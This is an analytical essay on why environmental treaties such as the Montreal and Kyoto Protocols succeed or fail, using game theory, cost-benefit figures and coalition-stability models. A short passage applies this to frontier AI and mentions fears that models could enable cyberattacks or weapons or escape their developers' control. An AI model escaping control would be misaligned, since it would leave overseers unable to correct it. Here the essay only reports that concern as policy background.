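# Why some environmental and security treaties succeed, and what this predicts for frontier AI

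## What counts as a successful treaty

International environmental agreements are treaties in which states promise to limit a harm that crosses their borders. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization counted more than 140 negotiated by the early 1990s, and their results have varied widely. The usual example of success is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Every state has joined the treaty. In November 2026, the head of the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, told members that they had phased out 99.5 percent of the chemicals.

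The climate treaties also attracted many members. About 150 countries signed the UN climate convention of 1992, and nearly every state later joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, though the United States left it in January 2026. Yet the world emitted about 75 percent more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 2024 than in 1990.

Political scientists have asked since the 1980s why states cooperate on some shared problems and not on others, and economists took up the same question around 1990. The two groups hardly read each other, as Neumayer (2001) complained in *How regime theory and the economic theory of international environmental cooperation*. People who call a treaty a success may mean any of four things, and it helps to separate these before comparing the two groups' answers.

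### Participation, compliance, depth and effectiveness

Participation is how many of the states that matter to a problem join the treaty. Other members don't count, so a fishing treaty among landlocked states would have no participation in this sense, however many states joined.

Compliance is whether members do what the treaty requires. It is hard to observe because governments usually report on themselves. At their November 2026 meeting, the parties to the Montreal Protocol were still discussing a gap between states' reported emissions of HFC-23, an industrial gas, and the levels scientists detect in the air.

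Depth is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it, and effectiveness is how much the treaty reduces the problem compared with what would have happened without it. Both depend on a comparison with a world that does not exist, and this is where most of the trouble starts. (Neumayer's own term, "deeper" cooperation, refers to the extra net benefit that cooperation brings, so it is closer to effectiveness than to depth as defined here.)

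Suppose ten states each emit 100 tons of a pollutant a year. Within five years, all ten will switch to a cleaner process because it saves money, and each will then emit 90 tons. Now they all sign a treaty that requires each to reach 90 tons in five years, and they all comply. Total emissions fall from 1,000 tons to 900. But the treaty has no depth, because it requires only what the states were about to do, and its effectiveness is zero, because emissions would have fallen to 900 tons without it.

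A different treaty might set a limit of 60 tons per country, but only six of the ten countries join, and one of the six breaks the limit by emitting 80. If the other five members emit 60 each and the four outsiders stay at 90, the total is 300 + 80 + 360 = 740 tons, 160 less than without the treaty. This treaty has worse participation and compliance than the other one, but it is the only one of the two that reduces pollution.

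Neumayer observes that once states cooperate, we cannot see what they would have done otherwise. He cites statistical work by James Murdoch and Todd Sandler suggesting that the main producers of ozone-destroying chemicals would have made most of their early cuts on their own, so even the standard example of a successful treaty is open to dispute. Similarly, carbon emissions have risen under the climate treaties, the standard example of failure, but they might have risen faster without those treaties.

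### Why restraint is hard to arrange

People within a country can bind each other by signing a contract, which a court enforces. States have no such authority above them. A state harmed by a broken treaty can go to the International Court of Justice, but the FAO points out that the Court cannot force the offender to defend itself or bear a punishment.

Protection of the ozone layer or the climate is a public good because no one can exclude others from the benefit, and one country's enjoyment of it leaves no less for the rest. A state that cuts its pollution therefore pays the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit. This tempts states to free ride, which means enjoying the benefit of others' restraint without restraining themselves. A government can do this by staying out of a treaty or by signing it and then not complying, and Neumayer stresses that an agreement has to deter both.

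Game theorists model the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. In one example, two states, A and B, must each decide whether to cut a pollutant that harms them both. A cut costs the state that makes it 3 and benefits each state by 2. The table shows the net payoffs, with A's first and B's second. The numbers are illustrative.

| | B cuts | B does not cut |
|---|---|---|
| **A cuts** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A does not cut** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

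If B cuts, A gets 1 by cutting and 2 by not cutting. If B does not cut, A gets −1 by cutting and 0 by not cutting. A therefore does better by not cutting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 0, although each would have got 1 if both had cut. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither state can do better by changing only its own choice. It can happen even when neither government is ignorant or malicious, and when both agree entirely about the science and would prefer that both cut.

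A promise to cut is not enough, because A still does better by not cutting when B keeps its promise. A large enough penalty would make cutting the better choice whatever B does. In the FAO's discussion of this game, each state agrees to lose 2 if it fails to cut. With the numbers above, A would then get 0 instead of 2 by free riding on B, and −2 instead of 0 if neither cut. But no authority above the states exists to collect the penalty.

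The dilemma arises only when a cut costs a state more than the benefit to itself but less than the combined benefit to both. If a cut cost 1.5 instead of 3, each state would gain by cutting alone and the two would not need a treaty. If it cost 5, even a joint cut would leave both worse off. The table also assumes that the states choose once, at the same moment. Governments deal with each other year after year and can respond to a neighbor's cheating, which makes cooperation more plausible than the table suggests, though how much more is disputed.

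Two states with a yes-or-no choice are of course a simplification. The FAO also sets out a model with *N* identical states, each of which chooses how much to cut. If *Q* is the total cut by all states and *q* is the cut by one of them, that state's net benefit is

*wQ* − *cq*²/2,

where *w* is the value to it of each unit that anyone cuts and *c* determines how quickly its own costs rise. A state that considers only itself goes on cutting until the last unit costs as much as that unit is worth to it, which gives *q* = *w*/*c*. If the states act together they count the benefit to all *N* of them, and each cuts *wN*/*c*, or *N* times as much. In the FAO's example there are ten states, *w* is 10 and *c* is 0.25. Acting alone, each state cuts 40 units and has a net benefit of 3,800. Under full cooperation each cuts 400 units and has a net benefit of 20,000.

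Even the selfish states cut 40 units each. If a treaty required exactly 40 units, all ten would join and comply fully, but the treaty would change nothing. Soon after states signed the conventions on climate and biological diversity at Rio de Janeiro, the FAO suggested that near-universal signature might mean full cooperation, or might mean that governments had written down what they intended to do anyway.

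### The ozone treaty in outline

The main chemicals in the ozone case are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. According to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA, 2026), air currents carry CFCs and similar compounds up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet radiation breaks them apart. The chlorine and bromine they release destroy ozone, with the help of the icy clouds that form over Antarctica. A thinner ozone layer lets more ultraviolet radiation reach the ground, which causes skin cancer and eye damage in people and harms crops and marine life.

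States took a first step with the Vienna Convention of 1985, a framework for research and consultation that set no limits on any chemical. That year, scientists reported the ozone hole, a severe seasonal thinning over Antarctica. Negotiators adopted the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987. Its first signatories were 24 countries and the European Community, and it came into force at the start of 1989. The original text was fairly modest, requiring members to halve their CFCs over about twelve years.

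The parties have since amended the Protocol five times and tightened its schedules six times, so that it now covers nearly 100 chemicals and requires an end to most production, not just a reduction. They also created a Multilateral Fund, through which richer parties pay for the changeover in developing countries. In November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, about half of it carried over from earlier years. The latest amendment, adopted at Kigali in 2016, concerns hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), replacement chemicals that do not deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate. Countries join each amendment separately, and in July 2026 the Ozone Secretariat was still urging 25 parties to ratify this one. World production and use of HFCs nevertheless peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), and almost all parties have met their initial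 targets.

The ozone layer is recovering slowly because ozone-depleting chemicals stay in the air for decades. A 2022 scientific assessment expected ozone to return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. *NASA Confirms* (Cassella, 2026) cites a more recent NASA estimate that puts the Antarctic recovery later, in the 2070s. The full successor to the 2022 assessment is due at the end of 2026.

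One reason for delay is that the Protocol exempts feedstocks, the chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals. Its negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 percent would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) finds that these emissions are now holding back recovery. *Repair delayed* (2026), an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, puts the possible delay from feedstocks and space debris together at up to a decade. Because leaking feedstock breaks no rule, members can comply fully with the treaty while it achieves less than they intended.

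The size of the ozone hole in any single year is a poor guide to the Montreal Protocol's effectiveness. The 2025 hole was among the smallest in recent decades, according to WMO (2026), while the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, which NOAA attributes to unusual winds. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, made a more useful comparison. He said the 2026 hole, which reached 10.5 million square miles, could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak. This comparison doesn't quite measure effectiveness either, because the Protocol had already been in force for eleven years by 2000. Without it, the peak might have been much higher or, if the skeptics are right about unilateral cuts, not so different.

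### Four explanations, and a new case

Scholars have offered four main explanations of why states managed this and have not managed something similar elsewhere. The first is that states accept deep commitments when their abatement cost, meaning what they give up by cutting back, is low and their vulnerability to the harm is high. The second is that, because no outside authority can compel states, a treaty holds only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving or breaking it and no outsider gains by joining. The third is that states reach agreement when a few firms make most of the harmful product and have a substitute to sell, as the American company DuPont did for CFCs. The fourth is leadership by a hegemon, a state strong enough to supply much of the common benefit itself or to make others contribute.

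These explanations overlap. For example, a good substitute lowers the cost of abatement, and a hegemon may impose the penalties that enforce an agreement. They all fit the ozone case reasonably well, so that case alone isn't enough to choose between them.

The question now also arises for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some researchers, politicians and people in the industry want states to limit or slow the growth of these models' capabilities. They fear the models will enable devastating cyberattacks or new weapons, or escape their developers' control, before anyone knows how to prevent it. If they are right, a state that holds back alone gives up the advantages of a stronger model and remains exposed to the models others build. This is A's position in the top right cell of the table.

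## Costs of cutting back and vulnerability to harm

The states in the FAO's model are identical, but real states differ in how much they suffer from a pollutant and in what cutting it would cost them. In *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy*, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (1994) use these two differences to explain why some governments demand strict international rules while others resist them. They argue that governments follow national self-interest, which depends mainly on vulnerability and abatement cost.

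### Pushers and draggers

The theory rates each state as high or low on both variables, which gives four types.

| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| **Low abatement cost** | Bystander | Pusher |
| **High abatement cost** | Dragger | Intermediate |

Pushers are countries that suffer badly from the problem and can cut back cheaply, so they demand strict rules. Draggers resist strict rules because cutting back would be expensive and the problem does them little harm. Bystanders also suffer little harm but could cut back cheaply, while intermediates suffer badly but would find cutting back expensive. Both groups should therefore take positions between those of pushers and draggers.

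A state's type can change. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002), in *National Self-interest*, point out that new technology often lowers abatement costs, and that draggers and intermediates should then accept stricter rules than they first wanted. The table implies a little less than this, because when cuts become cheap, an intermediate becomes a pusher, but a dragger becomes only a bystander, since its vulnerability is still low. Cheaper technology therefore better explains why a dragger would stop resisting strict rules than why it would start campaigning for them. To campaign, it needs another motive, such as having firms with the new technology to sell. Payments from richer states, such as those made through the Multilateral Fund, can also offset the cost of cuts.

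To test the theory, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta expressed abatement costs as a share of national income, so that they could compare the effort required of large and small economies. They measured vulnerability to ozone loss by skin cancer rates. This measure was rough, because skin cancer has other causes and they had too few countries to separate those causes out statistically. They also relied on what governments knew in the early 1980s, before it became clear that ozone loss would be worst near the poles.

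A country counted as vulnerable to acid rain if the acid falling on it far exceeded the critical load, meaning the amount an ecosystem can take without lasting damage. The cost estimates came from a model at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research center in Austria.

### The original tests

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta found that their predictions largely held for ozone, but two important countries fit poorly. The measures made West Germany a dragger and the United States an intermediate, yet both supported large cuts by the end of the negotiations. According to Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the United States proposed a 95 percent reduction in CFCs, the European Community wanted only a freeze, and the treaty's 50 percent cut was a compromise.

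Falling costs may explain both cases. The American negotiator Richard Benedick observed that West Germany announced a complete phase-out of CFCs for 1995 after its government concluded that alternatives were nearly ready for almost all uses. In the United States, industry dropped its opposition to international controls in 1986, apparently because it had made progress on substitutes. This fits the theory, but it is an explanation in hindsight, and anyone who had applied the original measures in the early 1980s would have misjudged the country that did most to bring the treaty about.

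The theory did worse on acid rain. Sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from burning fuel drift across borders and acidify lakes, forests and soils. In the Helsinki Protocol of 1985, Canada and a group of European states promised to cut their sulfur emissions, or the amount crossing their borders, by 30 percent from 1980 levels by 1993. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta explained the pushers well, but the other three types behaved much alike, mostly passively.

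*The Impact of International and Domestic Factors* (Sprinz, 1992) gives figures for 24 European countries that help show what went wrong. The sulfur cut would have cost the countries that ratified the protocol an average of 0.20 percent of national income a year, and the others 1.05 percent. The ratifiers were also more vulnerable, scoring 4.65 against 3.54 on an index where the worst-affected countries score 6, but a difference this size could easily be due to chance.

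The table below sorts the countries into the four types, using Sprinz's figures for each country and dividing them at the average for each variable. It also shows how many countries of each type ratified.

| | Lower vulnerability | Higher vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| **Lower abatement cost** | 6 of 9 (bystanders) | 8 of 9 (pushers) |
| **Higher abatement cost** | 1 of 4 (draggers) | 0 of 2 (intermediates) |

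Cost separates the countries that ratified from those that did not far better than vulnerability does. Of the 18 countries with lower costs, 14 ratified. Bulgaria was the only one of the six higher-cost countries to ratify, with an estimated cost of 1.81 percent of national income. Among the more vulnerable countries, 8 of 11 ratified, compared with 7 of 13 less vulnerable ones.

Both the cost and vulnerability measures have flaws that limit what we can conclude from this. The ratifiers were more than twice as rich per head as the others, and the same cost is a smaller share of a larger income, so the cost variable partly measures wealth. For Belgium, Finland and France the estimated cost rounds to zero, which suggests that they may have promised little beyond what they were going to do anyway. The vulnerability index puts Sweden and Norway below average, although Sweden had raised the issue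 at a UN conference in 1972. About 90 percent of the sulfur that fell on these two countries came from elsewhere, and Sprinz found that ratifiers received a significantly larger share of their sulfur from abroad than the others did (69 percent against 47 percent). A country in this position can't solve the problem by cutting its own emissions, so it has an unusually strong reason to want a treaty, which critical loads alone don't capture.

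Cost and vulnerability alone don't explain why Britain refused to sign. Its cost was only 0.04 percent of national income, the same as Austria's or Denmark's. Its environment department was willing to sign, but according to Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's 1994 article, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher overruled it.

### Climate policy

Climate change is a harder test of the theory because its costs and harms are larger, more varied and more uncertain. Rowlands (1995), in *Explaining national climate change policies*, estimated costs and vulnerability for 24 mostly rich countries and compared the positions these predicted with the actual ones. He measured vulnerability by combining the effects of sea-level rise with those on agriculture. For costs, he used earlier studies where he could, and otherwise a country's projected energy needs and its scope for switching fuels. The theory correctly predicted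 the positions of 11 of the 24 countries. Random guessing would have got about eight right, since there were three possible predictions (active support, passivity and resistance).

Another researcher, Kawashima, interviewed experts in five industrialized countries, and the results fit the theory better. Experts in the Netherlands, Germany, Britain and Japan mentioned concern about the effects of climate change, while the Americans stressed the cost of cutting emissions. This matched the countries' positions, as the United States lagged behind the other four. But the experts also said that political leaders in the Netherlands, Germany and Japan had pushed for cuts regardless of the scientific evidence or the cost, that pressure within the European Union had moved Britain, and that Japan wanted an active international role.

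The Paris Agreement allows a test on many more countries. An undergraduate thesis, Schuster (2018), *Explaining the Negotiating Positions of Countries Within the Paris Agreement*, found that 37 of 116 countries (32 percent) had taken the predicted position, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. Five predicted draggers, including China and South Africa, were classified as pushers. The measures may explain the mismatch, because Schuster judged each pledge against an estimate of the country's fair share of the global effort, based on its past emissions. A country that industrialized late has a small share and can exceed it without making a demanding pledge.

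Tubi, Fischhendler and Feitelson (2012), in *The effect of vulnerability on climate change mitigation policies*, studied more than 90 countries between 1990 and 2011 and found that the damage a country could expect from climate change had no effect on its policies to limit emissions. They attributed this to the uncertainty of damage estimates. *Too calm in the storm?*, a recent working paper by Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2025), found that more vulnerable countries did less, even after allowing for income, population, democracy and dependence on fossil fuels. On its vulnerability index, Canada scores about 30 and Paraguay about 40. Each additional point was associated with 27 percent lower odds of pledging a numerical target under the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, and 12.5 percent lower odds under the Paris Agreement. More vulnerable countries also passed fewer climate laws.

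These results count against the idea that countries will act once the damage gets bad enough. They count less strongly against Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's theory, for two reasons. First, the index that Galanis and colleagues used includes a country's ability to adapt, so a high score partly reflects weak institutions, which also make it harder to pass laws and draw up targets. Second, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta aimed to explain support for international rules, not domestic policy. A small island state emits so little that its own cuts would hardly affect the sea level. It may therefore demand a strict treaty, as the small island states have done, but pass few climate laws at home, so it would appear to be doing little in a statistical test that counts laws.

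### Montreal and Kyoto in American figures

Sunstein, an American law professor, applied similar reasoning to the United States' response to the Montreal and Kyoto Protocols. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on greenhouse gases for industrialized countries only. It called for the United States to cut its emissions to 7 percent below the 1990 level by 2008–2012, but the country never ratified it. Sunstein argues that the United States was enthusiastic about Montreal because it was an excellent bargain for Americans, and refused Kyoto because it looked like a terrible one.

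The table gives his figures for the costs and benefits to the United States, in billions of dollars.

| | Benefits | Costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Montreal's limits, US acting alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto's limits, US acting alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

The Montreal figures, in 1985 dollars, came from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The Kyoto figures, in 1990 dollars, are unofficial; Sunstein compiled them from the work of the academic economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. The zero in the last row is his rough assumption.

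Most of the Montreal Protocol's value came from preventing disease. The EPA projected more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165 if states did nothing, and about 200,000 if they halved their CFCs. The treaty would have paid for itself even if the EPA had overestimated the benefits a hundredfold. The United States would also have gained by making the cuts alone, so by these figures it did not face the prisoner's dilemma described earlier.

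The United States wanted a treaty partly because the benefits of acting alone would not have lasted. Forecasts at the time put ozone loss in 2050 at 15.7 percent without controls, 10.4 percent if only the United States cut emissions, and 1.9 percent with the treaty. By 2100, as other countries' emissions grew, the corresponding losses would be 50, 49 and 1.2 percent.

The Kyoto Protocol would have cost the United States more than it gained, even if every party had complied. Nordhaus and Boyer expected the treaty to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, largely because it did not limit emissions from China, India and other developing countries. They also expected the United States to suffer less from climate change than most countries would. Their estimates of the cost to the United States ranged from $91 billion, if countries could trade emission permits worldwide, to $852 billion with no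 effective trading. Even the lowest estimate is more than seven times the estimated benefit.

Kyoto was much cheaper for some of the countries that accepted it. By 1997, Russia's emissions had already fallen to about 70 percent of their 1990 level as its economy shrank, and its target allowed them to return to 100 percent. Germany's emissions were below their 1990 level because industry in the former East Germany had collapsed, and Britain had already made most of its promised reduction. Britain had been one of the main opponents of strict controls on CFCs, which it exported in large quantities, but it became a leading advocate of action on climate change. The costs of each treaty seem to explain this reversal better than the idea that some nations care more about the environment than others.

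Magraw (2008), in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, objected to this use of cost-benefit analysis. He argued that estimates for climate change are too speculative to mean much, because no one could predict the likelihood or effects of a catastrophe such as a halt of the Gulf Stream, or put a sensible price on damage to cultures or ecosystems. The results also depend heavily on the discount rate, the rate at which analysts mark down future benefits. In addition, governments meant Kyoto as a first step. Developing countries refused to accept limits until rich ones had shown they would cut their own emissions, so an analysis of Kyoto alone leaves out the benefits of any later agreements it might have made possible.

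These are good reasons not to let such figures decide policy. But Sunstein was trying to explain American policy, not defend it. He accepted that the numbers were disputable, and his argument requires only that American politicians believed Kyoto was a bad deal.

Magraw's account of how the government worked is a bigger problem for the cost-benefit explanation of US policy on Kyoto. Magraw, a US official from 1992 to 2001, said that no commonly accepted cost-benefit analysis had played a strong role in that policy. When one of his staff asked President Bush why he would not sign Kyoto, Bush reportedly answered that it "wouldn't be cool." Magraw put more weight on a Congress hostile to regulation, bitter partisanship, the second Bush administration's ties to the oil industry and the Senate's general reluctance to approve environmental treaties. The Senate had not even approved the Law of the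 Sea Convention, which Presidents Clinton and Bush, industry and environmental groups all supported.

The evidence for Sunstein's account is better for Montreal than for Kyoto. In 1987, the Reagan administration was divided over CFCs, and a participant recalled that a study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers helped break the deadlock by showing that the benefits of limiting them far exceeded the costs. No single study seems to have had this effect on Kyoto. The Senate never voted on the treaty, because neither president submitted it. But a few months before the Kyoto conference, it voted 95–0 for a resolution against any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy or that set no limits for developing countries. The resolution shows that senators were worried about the cost, whether or not they had read a cost-benefit analysis.

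### Harm as governments perceive it

In Sunstein's version of the argument, governments' beliefs about costs and harms are what count. This points to the main objection to the 1994 theory, that states respond to perceived harm, which can change while the actual danger stays the same.

The history of the ozone problem supports this. After the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, while most Europeans were relatively indifferent. In 1982, American delegates to the international talks said they would not have banned CFCs in aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they knew by 1982. A few years later, after the discovery of the ozone hole, the United States was demanding drastic cuts. Americans' susceptibility to skin cancer is unlikely to have changed so quickly. West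 Germany's government similarly changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s, when Germans learned how badly their forests were damaged.

Some political scientists therefore looked at the people who shape governments' beliefs. Peter Haas attributed much of the ozone agreement to what he called an "epistemic community," an international network of specialists who share views on the causes of a problem and what to do about it. He argued that its members persuaded officials and in some cases held government posts themselves. Karen Litfin, in *Ozone Discourses* (1994), was more doubtful that agreement among scientists had decided the outcome. The science was still uncertain in 1987, and she stressed the role of intermediaries, such as EPA officials, who chose how to present it. The negotiators had agreed not to consider the ozone hole because no one had yet established its cause, but she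 thought it influenced them anyway by making a catastrophe easier to believe in.

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta accepted much of this in 2002. They agreed that vulnerability alone may not move a government and that decision makers respond to a scientifically informed perception of risk. They replied that the theory can include perceived vulnerability and perceived cost, which makes it better at explaining change. China, for example, should favor stronger emissions limits if it comes to see a greater threat to its low-lying coast. They did not accept that experts or international institutions could replace national interests in the explanation. If scientists everywhere reach the same conclusions, their agreement can't explain why governments respond so differently.

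This reply is fair, but it risks circular reasoning. If researchers infer that a government perceived a serious threat because it supported a treaty, or that it did not because it opposed one, the theory can account for any outcome and predicts nothing. They have to measure perceptions separately from the positions they are trying to explain, and preferably beforehand.

Sprinz attempted this for acid rain. He interviewed 120 specialists from governments, legislatures, industry, environmental groups and science in eight European countries, and many of them also filled in a questionnaire. Respondents in countries that had promised to cut nitrogen oxides by 30 percent rated acid rain as a considerably more important problem than those in countries that had not. He found no significant difference for the sulfur protocol. But he held the interviews in 1990 and 1991, some years after both agreements,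 and a government's decision to sign may itself have made people take the problem more seriously. *Political Economy of Climate Change Policy*, a study published by Oxford's Smith School, found that countries whose citizens know more about climate change adopt more effective climate policies, whether or not they are democracies. This supports the idea that perceptions matter, though climate policies could also make citizens better informed.

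The Montreal Protocol may be the best case for a predictive version of the theory, even though the original measures got it wrong. The American government estimated the treaty's cost at $21 billion, about half a percent of one year's national income, and its benefits at more than a hundred times as much. Classifying the United States by these estimates instead of by general indicators would have made it a pusher. Officials in Washington had reached similar conclusions before the treaty, so this would not have required hindsight. The theory seems to work when governments have made reasonably clear estimates of their own costs and harms, and those estimates can be found. For climate change, the estimates have been much less clear.

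The theory rates states' costs and vulnerability as high or low relative to other states with the same problem. Even with perfect information about perceptions, it could therefore predict which states will push hardest for a treaty, but not whether states will agree on anything demanding. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta recognized this and suggested measuring costs and vulnerability on a common scale across many problems, which would show where to expect more pushers and stricter rules. Sunstein's dollar figures provide such a scale for one country and two treaties. A common scale would still leave out the temptation to free ride, which pushers face too.

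## Agreements that enforce themselves

Even a state that badly wants a strict treaty would rather have others make the cuts. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett (1994) concluded that when many countries share a resource and each reasons this way, an agreement can do little to improve on what they would do without one.

### Joining and leaving

The theory treats a treaty as a three-stage game, which Barrett sets out in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013). Each state first decides on its own whether to join. The members then choose the cuts that are best for them as a group. Finally, each outsider chooses the cut that is best for itself.

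Economists call a treaty's members a coalition, and they call the coalition stable, or self-enforcing, if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. A state considering leaving has to take into account that the smaller group left behind will choose smaller cuts. Economists borrowed this test from research on price-fixing cartels, where a firm outside the cartel benefits from the high price without limiting its own output. The basic model also assumes that there is only one treaty, that any state may join it, that states decide once and simultaneously, and that members keep their promises (Finus 2008, *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*).

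The table applies the same formula to coalitions of different sizes, using the FAO's example of ten identical states that each cut 40 units when acting alone.

| Members | Cut by each member | Net benefit of each member | Net benefit of each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 |
| 9 | 360 | 16,600 | 32,600 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – |

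A coalition of all ten states is unstable because any one of them can leave and get 32,600 instead of 20,000. A coalition of four is also unstable, because a member that leaves gets 6,200 instead of 5,600. A coalition of three is stable, because a member gets 4,600 whether it stays or leaves, and an outsider that joins gets 5,600 instead of 6,200. A coalition of two is stable too, but only because a third state is indifferent between joining and staying out. With three members and seven outsiders, the ten states together cut 640 units, compared with 400 without a treaty and 4,000 under full cooperation.

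Sartzetakis and Diamantoudi (2002), in *Stable International Environmental Agreements*, solved the standard quadratic model and found that with five countries, or no matter how many more there are, a stable agreement has only two, three or four members. They also found that the members' welfare in a stable agreement is close to the lowest it would be at any size.

### Why large coalitions form when there is little to gain

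*A simple dynamic climate cooperation model* (Kováč and Schmidt, 2019) starts from a simpler version of the model. Each of *N* countries either abates or does not. Every country gains *b* for each country that abates, including itself, and a country that abates loses *c*. Because *c* is greater than *b* but less than *Nb*, this is a prisoner's dilemma.

A coalition of *k* members gains by abating if *kb* is at least *c*. The stable coalition is the smallest one that meets this condition, so its size is *c*/*b* rounded up to a whole number. If one member left, the others would no longer gain from abating and would stop, so the member that left would lose the benefit of their abatement. In any larger coalition, a member could leave and the rest would keep abating.

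The table gives three examples with 100 countries and *b* = 1. The numbers are illustrative.

| Cost of abating (*c*) | Stable coalition | Net benefit of each member | Net benefit of each outsider | Net benefit of each country if all abate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 96.5 |
| 60.5 | 61 | 0.5 | 61 | 39.5 |
| 99.5 | 100 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |

When abatement is cheap, full cooperation would be worth 96.5 to each country, but only four countries join. When abatement costs almost as much as it is worth to the whole world, every country joins a treaty that brings each of them 0.5. Members get 0.5 in all three cases. Large coalitions form when there is little to gain from them, which economists call the paradox of international agreements. Nearly universal participation therefore isn't good evidence that a treaty achieves much.

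The model does not specify which four countries join in the first row. Each of the four would rather be among the 96 that stay out, and if fewer than three expect to join, none of them has a reason to.

The Montreal Protocol looks like a counterexample, because every state joined and the benefits were enormous. The model may not fit the treaty's most important members. By Sunstein's figures, the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, so its cost *c* was below its benefit *b* and it had no reason to free ride. That doesn't explain why nearly 200 other states joined, many of which used few CFCs and had little to gain from their own cuts.

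### Threats to walk away

The four members in the first row stay together because each knows that the other three would give up if it left. Negotiators can try to create the same pressure among more countries with a minimum-participation clause, under which a treaty binds nobody until enough countries have ratified it. If the clause requires all 100 countries, each gets 96.5 if it joins and nothing if it refuses, so it should join.

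But if one country refuses anyway, the other 99 can let the treaty lapse and get nothing, or drop the clause, go ahead and get 95.5 each. They would surely go ahead, so a country that expects this can safely refuse. The clause is believable only if the countries left after a refusal would really prefer to give up, so the highest number of countries it can credibly require is still four.

Something like this happened with the Kyoto Protocol, whose limits became binding only once many countries had ratified it. After the United States announced that it would not ratify, the others stayed with the treaty. Barrett (2008) writes in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that Canada and Japan would ratify only if they received generous credit for the carbon their forests and land absorb. The concession kept up participation but reduced what the treaty achieved.

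Renegotiation also weakens the more hopeful argument that states can discipline each other because they deal with each other year after year. Game theorists have proved that sufficiently patient players can sustain full cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by threatening to stop cooperating if anyone cheats. Barrett objects in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that this result assumes states cannot renegotiate, although they often do. After one state has cheated, the others may do better by forgiving it than by carrying out a punishment that also hurts them. He finds that when three or more players can renegotiate, a self-enforcing treaty may be unable to sustain full cooperation.

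Several newer models produce much larger coalitions, mainly by giving the remaining members a better reason not to go ahead when a country refuses to join. In Kováč and Schmidt's full model, states that fail to sign a treaty now can negotiate again in the next round. In the example from the first row of the table, if everyone expects all 100 countries to join but one refuses, the other 99 can sign at once and get 95.5 each in every later round, or wait one round for the full treaty and then get 96.5 each. They will wait if a round's delay reduces the treaty's value to them by less than about 1 percent. The country that refused then gains nothing, and the delay hurts it too.

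When countries are less patient, the coalition is smaller but still well above four members. If they value a payoff 10 percent less for each round it is delayed, and the countries expected to join are picked at random each time, the same reasoning gives stable coalitions of 27 to 34 members.

The result depends on the assumptions that states can sign only one long-term treaty, comply with it once they have signed, and believe that a better treaty is likely if they wait. The last assumption seems the most doubtful, since the states that went ahead with Kyoto had little reason to think the United States would return in the next round. Kováč and Schmidt acknowledge that such models are sensitive to small details of how countries negotiate, but suggest that real negotiations may be equally sensitive.

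Marco Battaglini and Bård Harstad (2016) found that large coalitions can form in a model where a treaty limits emissions but can't control investment in clean technology, and its members choose how long it lasts. States underinvest if they expect a short agreement, so the prospect of one discourages members from leaving. In *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021) dropped the assumption that members do whatever is best for the group. In their model, each member gives the others' welfare less weight than its own.

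This less demanding treaty attracts more members. In the first row of the table, suppose each member values a benefit to another member at a tenth of a benefit to itself. With 26 members, each values its own abatement at 1 + (25 × 0.1) = 3.5, which just covers the cost. With 25 members it would not, so all 26 have to stay, and each gets 22.5 instead of 0.5. Colombo and colleagues find that loose agreements raise total welfare more than tight ones, although they may not last as long.

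Some of the old difficulty remains, though. If one of the 26 left, the other 25 would each get 21.5 by continuing, and only the weak terms of their own treaty would stop them, so they would have good reason to rewrite those terms.

### Trade restrictions

A treaty can also penalize countries that stay out. In the first row of the table, a country that joins an existing coalition pays 3.5 and gets 1 back from its own abatement, so joining costs it *c* − *b*, or 2.5. Suppose that members restrict trade with outsiders, and that each outsider loses 0.05 for every member. With 20 members, an outsider loses 1, which is less than the cost of joining, so it stays out. With 50, it loses 2.5 and is indifferent. With more than 50, it joins, and each new member increases the loss to the remaining outsiders, until all 100 countries are members. A country that then left would get 94.05 instead of 96.5.

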